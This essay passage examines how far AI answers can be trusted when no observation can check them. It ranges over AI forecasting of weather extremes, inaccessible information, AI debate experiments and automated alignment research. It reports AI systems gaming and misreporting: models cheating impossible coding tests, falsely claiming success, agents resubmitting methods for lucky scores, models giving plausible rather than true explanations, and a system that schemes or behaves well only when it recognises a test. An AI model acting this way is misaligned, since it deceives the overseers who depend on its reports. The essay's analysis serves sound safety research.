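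Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based ensemble forecasts for 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for one AI ensemble and 11% to 21% for the other. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so much of the gap came from errors that were easy to fix. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

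The advantage varies with the kind of weather. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that AI's lead in forecasting heat grew as temperatures went further beyond the local record, while its lead in forecasting wind shrank. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report that the best AI ensemble predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based one. The AI ensemble still tended to underestimate the cyclones' strongest winds.

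These studies are good evidence that AI can forecast local records, but they don't overturn the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville, so a global model's training data probably includes such heat. None of the three studies removed the strongest events from the training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

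Tsao and colleagues tested a model that generates complete rainstorms in southeast Texas from their first hours. They withheld 96 extreme storm sequences from it, including Harvey, and then used it to generate extreme storms without giving it the real storms' duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. From one hour of Harvey's rain, the model generated storms with a median of 268 millimetres over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data.

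This is some evidence that the model can extrapolate, although its storms tend to be too long and too wet. Tsao and colleagues caution that generated storms should be treated as scenarios, not as extra years of record. Generating a million storms would not change n in the 3/n rule.

### Where the evidence has to come from

A generated storm can show what might happen but not how often to expect it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which had travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered simulation, the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Emergency planners can use that storm in an exercise, but insurers also need to know its probability.

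One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to run physics-based simulations and use AI to choose which ones to continue. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran 400 simulations of summer weather in a climate model. At intervals, an AI predicted which ones were heading towards a heat wave, and the program copied those and dropped others while keeping track of how this changed the probabilities. This method gave accurate estimates for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years in that model. When the researchers used the AI alone to generate the weather, its estimates were wrong even for events that occur every few decades.

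Lancelin and colleagues could check their results because the climate model was simple enough to run 50,000 times. They do not address how closely the model's rare heat waves match real ones. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) uses AI to generate very large numbers of possible weather histories and acknowledges that checking the most extreme events is "by definition difficult or impossible".

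Evidence about an unprecedented storm has to come mainly from similar storms elsewhere, or from physical laws that scientists have tested on ordinary weather. AI can make much better use of both, but it still depends on physics. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) says that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling".

Nuclear war has no comparable past cases to study, and no equations describe how a frightened leader will respond to a warning. The best available evidence concerns the steps that could lead to war, especially near misses. Governments have kept many records of near misses secret, and an AI that searched newly released archives might find false alarms that nobody has counted. That would improve the estimate of how often false alarms occur, but not of how often a leader who believed one would launch.

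## How far can an AI's answer be trusted when no observation can check it?

An AI asked how likely a leader is to launch nuclear missiles after a false alarm, or what Californians will earn in 2061, will give an estimate and sensible reasons for it. The stadium manager could rely on the engineer's report because people can throw balls and check whether engineers get such calculations right. When nobody can check an AI's answer this way, people have to base their trust on how well the AI answers other questions, or on an inspection of its reasoning.

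### Information that training can reach

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on what they can check also turns out to get it right, and as inaccessible otherwise. For example, we can train a model to predict what Alice will say next because we can check its predictions. The model may come to represent what Alice is thinking, because that helps to predict her words, but nobody can compare its description of her thoughts with the thoughts themselves.

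Long-range predictions are a borderline case. Suppose developers train a model to predict the next day's events and then ask it about the next month. If the model has learned to simulate the underlying processes accurately, it may only need to run the simulation for longer. Christiano didn't know whether models would generalise this way, and he was wary of relying on it.

A model that forecasts London's temperature could learn either of two simple rules. One predicts that it will be as warm as today, and the other adds the usual seasonal change. Over a single day the seasonal change is only about a tenth of a degree, far less than ordinary changes in the weather, so daily tests would hardly distinguish the rules. A developer who had seen only daily scores would have almost no evidence about which rule the model had learned, even though the rules' forecasts from July to January differ by about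 13°C.

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a hypothetical group of people who have machine learning but have never heard of Newton's mechanics. They train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions very accurately. They then want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can't reward true explanations, because they don't know which ones are true, so they reward short and plausible ones. The model may then learn to give whatever explanation its trainers will find plausible, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. A capable model that followed this policy would do at least as well in training as an honest one.

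Flint assumes that the model has learned Newton's laws along the way, which is doubtful. One reader objected that people could predict the positions of the stars long before Newton. The model that Mullainathan and his colleagues trained on simulated planets never learned the law of gravity. Such a model may not contain a correct explanation that better training could bring out.

Flint concludes that we have to understand how a model works internally, instead of judging it only by its outputs. He wants engineers to design more of an AI system from principles they understand, as they do with aeroplanes, and to rely less on searching for any program that scores well. Christiano replied that search currently produces much better AI than design does, but that AI systems may become good designers.

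Looking inside a model would help more with the question about Alice's thoughts than with the one about Californian earnings. Christiano was mainly concerned with cases in which a model has information that people can't get it to report reliably. Even if researchers could confirm from a model's internal workings that the earnings figure it reported for 2061 was its actual estimate, they still wouldn't know whether the estimate was right, because the model has no observations of those earnings either.

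### Judging an answer by its source

If we can't check an answer against the world, we can still examine the answer itself and the process that produced it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the example of a detective questioning a murder suspect, Bob. The detective believes Bob's account of his evening partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing it.

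Suppose Bob would give such an account 80% of the time if he were innocent and could invent it 10% of the time if he were guilty. The account then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of innocence. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent the same account 80% of the time when guilty, so the ratio would be 1 and the account would not favour innocence at all. A well-argued answer from an AI is likewise weaker evidence if the AI could argue just as well for a false one.

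Researchers can judge the process by studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from questions they can check to questions they can't. Carlsmith imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can mark answers only at the first two. They train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. The evidence is weak if the answers that look correct to people are the correct ones at the first two levels but not always at the third. It could be worthless if the AI is deliberately misleading its testers.

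Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the parts of it that experiments or formal proofs can check, because people have a good record of evaluating that kind of work in physics and biology. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and in thinking about the distant future, where they can argue for years without ever learning the answer.

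He proposes automating the experimental part first. AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, such as debates between AIs, tests of how training generalises, and tools for reading a model's internal workings. People would use the improved methods to judge the research that experiments can't check directly. This order is sensible because nobody has to solve the hardest evaluation problem before starting. Judging that research would still rely on generalisation, but by then researchers would know much more about when generalisation fails.

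*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* proposes a related change to training, in which AI systems are rewarded for sound reasoning steps instead of results. It lists long-range forecasting and policy decisions among the tasks this could help with. That makes sense, since the results of a 35-year forecast arrive far too late to be used in training. But the method requires a judge who can tell whether each step is sound.

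### Two AIs debate preschool

Debate is the best-known method for helping such a judge. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the aim is to let people with limited time and knowledge verify work too complex for them to judge directly. If an argument has a thousand steps, the opponent can point to the one that fails, and the judge has to examine only that step.

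*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the non-expert judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true, did not improve.

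An accuracy of 57.6% is still modest. It gives a verdict a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 if judges are equally reliable whichever statement is true. Groups of judges using weighted voting reached 65.3%, a ratio of about 1.9. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

Earlier findings were also mixed. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but otherwise did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between supervisor and AI. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports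 no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

These weaknesses may shrink as researchers improve the rules and the judges. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) recommends experiments on which kinds of argument, and which ways of breaking up a question, lead people towards the truth in areas where answers are hard to verify. But suppose the method already worked perfectly, and California asked two AIs to debate whether transitional kindergarten will raise earnings at 40 by enough to justify its cost. They begin by splitting the question into parts:

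| Part of the question | What could settle it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did the smaller programme raise reading scores? | State test records |
| Were children on either side of the birthday cutoff otherwise alike? | Family and birth records |
| Did earlier generations who read better at eight earn more at 40? | Older long-term studies |
| Will that link between reading and earnings still hold in 2061? | Nothing yet |

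The debate could remove a lot of bad reasoning. Suppose the AI arguing in favour cites the reading scores, then cites a surrogate index calculated from the same scores as if it were separate evidence. Its opponent points this out, and the judge can confirm it in a minute. The opponent then claims the children who attended came from richer families, and the records show that they didn't.

Eventually both AIs agree that the programme must raise annual earnings by $700 to be worthwhile, and that it will raise them by $1,500 if the old link between reading and earnings holds and by nothing if it doesn't. One AI puts the chance that the link will hold at 80%, for an expected gain of $1,200. The other puts it at 20%, for an expected gain of $300, because it thinks machines will do most of the work for which employers now pay good readers. Neither can point to a mistake in the other's reasoning,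 and the judge can't settle the disagreement because it is about wages in 2061, which can't yet be looked up.

Debate can also fail because the judges lack the skill to recognise a correct answer, a problem that better AI might overcome. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AIs debate it. The answer there may already follow from existing mathematics, so a more skilled judge would help, but that skill would not help a judge assess a claim about wages in 2061.

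### An AI that nobody can safely test

AI developers face a similar problem, with more at stake, when they decide whether a new system is safe. They want to know how it will behave when it has a real opportunity to do serious harm, and the direct test would be to give it that opportunity and watch what it does.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note to colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but gives less evidence about how it affects patients. Someone who wants an AI that makes money can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones, starting with a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. The note suggests that alignment may have no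 test that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. This matters less if each generation of AI closely resembles the last, because experience with today's systems is then a better guide to the next ones.

When no observation can check an AI's answer, researchers rely on proxies. They test whether the system is honest, look for warning signs in its internal activity, and experiment on weaker models they have trained to misbehave. A proxy can look good even when the outcome that matters is bad, as can happen with surrogate measures in medical trials.

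In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI does much of the research on whether the next one is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, the probability that the new system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, because some of the work requires judgments that people make unreliably and can't easily check. One such judgment is how much a good result on an honesty test reveals about a far more capable system.

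Errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because training rewards work that human reviewers approve of. Suppose an AI's reports contain 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. If training then teaches the AI to avoid the errors they caught, the next reports contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, and the reviewers catch only 9 of those 50. The work has improved, but the share of errors they catch has fallen from 50% to 18%.

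AIs that do research can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Bowkis and colleagues add that current systems already misreport their work. When developers set impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as the work gets harder to verify.

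Science has often recovered from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. That mistake did little damage in the meantime, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

### What automated safety research has achieved

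Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer more hopeful evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small language model. They studied ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and giving in to harmful requests. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and saw the scores on several benchmarks.

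For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The best methods kept their advantage in models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all the open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on each. The contest was unequal because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150. Monitoring also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The study's researchers excluded those runs.

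This is good support for Carlsmith's view that AI can automate the experimental part of alignment research. It is also compatible with Bowkis and colleagues' warning, which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason for choosing faults that benchmarks can measure. The small models in the study could not have done serious harm, so the results don't show what a much more capable system would do with a real opportunity.

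Proxies may be more reliable when several different ones are used together. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. Several benchmarks with different approaches were harder to satisfy without a real change in behaviour. Similarly, ten safety studies that rely on the same assumption can provide weaker evidence than two that rely on different assumptions.

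### Ten studies and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI is not scheming. The combined case looks very strong if the papers are independent, but all ten could be misleading if they depend on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave.

Simple numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the AI is safe and a 10% chance if it isn't, so one favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 9. Ten independent favourable results would have a joint ratio of

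9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the AI can't tell when it is being tested. There is a 10% chance that this is false, whether or not the AI is safe, and if it is false then every study will come out favourable regardless. An unsafe AI therefore has at least a 10% chance of passing all ten. A safe AI can't have more than a 100% chance of doing so, which means that

joint ratio ≤ 1 / 0.1 = 10

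The exact figure is lower still:

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1¹⁰) ≈ 4.1

Someone who began with even odds should now think the AI is about 81% likely to be safe. Anyone who treated the studies as independent would be almost certain that it is safe, even if they had read every study correctly.

Under the same assumption, a single favourable study would have had a ratio of 4.8, so ten are slightly less reassuring than one. Even a safe AI would then pass all ten only 35% of the time, so a perfect record is a sign that something may be wrong with the tests.

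More studies of the same kind, however many, could never raise the ratio above 10, but testing the assumption could. If tests reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the ratio for the same ten results would rise to about 36. A single new study that relied on a different assumption, with an independent 10% chance of being false, would multiply the ratio of 4.1 by 4.8, bringing it to about 20.

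People share assumptions too, but AI could make the problem worse. Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, and they can produce far more papers than anyone could check for hidden connections. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate and decomposition don't solve this, because they don't specify how to combine parts whose errors are related. A judge could correctly approve each of the ten studies and still multiply their ratios as if the errors were unrelated.

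Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AIs can predict groups of related events, where treating the events as independent gives the wrong answer. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and seeing which ones a second team finds with AI assistance. A third proposal is to have an AI condense a large collection of papers into a few new studies that people can examine closely. Researchers could try all three now, and the results would help show how often the failures that Bowkis and colleagues describe occur in practice.

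### What to request instead of an answer

An AI that can't give a trustworthy answer can still do work that people can check and use. In the debate about preschool, for instance, the AIs could report that the programme is worthwhile if the old link has more than a 47% chance of holding ($700 divided by $1,500). Legislators would still have to judge that chance, but they would know that their decision depends on it.

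More generally, we can ask an AI for four things:

| Request | For transitional kindergarten | For a next-generation AI |
|---|---|---|
| The rival hypotheses | The gains in reading lead to higher earnings, or they fade, or employers stop paying for the skill | The system behaves well everywhere, or only where it recognises a test |
| An observation that would separate them | Graduation records now, and earnings at 25 around 2032 | Its behaviour in a test that it can't distinguish from ordinary use |
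| Bounds | The range of effects on earnings that fits the early results under each stated assumption | The highest likelihood ratio that the favourable studies can justify |
| Data to start collecting | Children's social skills, and a lasting link between school and tax records | Every near miss from the first day of limited use |

People can check most of this without waiting for the outcome, by testing whether a proposed rival fits the existing data and by recalculating the bounds. The list of rivals may be incomplete, as the tests of AI models' imagination suggest, but people can spot and add a missing rival more easily when the AI gives them a list than when it gives them a single, confidently stated number.

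The plan for collecting data is the most urgent of the four, because some measurements are possible only now. If nobody records how today's 4-year-olds get on with other children, no AI in 2061 will be able to recover that information. Researchers would then be unable to tell whether preschool had raised these children's earnings by improving their social skills. An AI can help by working out which measurements future researchers are most likely to need.

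### Decisions that can be undone

The state still has to act before the data arrive. Suppose it is considering a 40-year programme with a 60% chance of working. The programme will gain $100 million if it works and lose $100 million if it doesn't, spread evenly over the years. The state can commit to all 40 years or choose a version it can stop at any time, for instance by renting classrooms instead of building them. At some point, evidence will show for certain whether the programme works.

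| When the evidence arrives | Expected gain if the state can't stop | Expected gain if it can | Value of being able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |
| After 10 years | $20 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| After 30 years | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| After 40 years | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |

If the evidence comes before the decision, the state avoids a programme that doesn't work, and being able to stop later is worth nothing. Evidence that comes after the decision is useful only if the state can still stop the programme. If it comes after 10 years, stopping a failed programme limits the loss to $25 million, so it would be worth paying up to $30 million extra for the reversible version. After that, the later the evidence arrives, the less money stopping saves. AI may be able to help find a reliable early sign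 of failure, which would therefore make a reversible programme more valuable.

Few decisions are completely reversible. California could change transitional kindergarten for next year's children, but it can't give this year's four-year-olds the year again. An AI company can start with a small group of users and restrict what the system is allowed to do, but that protects people only if harmful behaviour would show up while the company can still withdraw the system and repair the damage. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them, and the company can't get the copies back.
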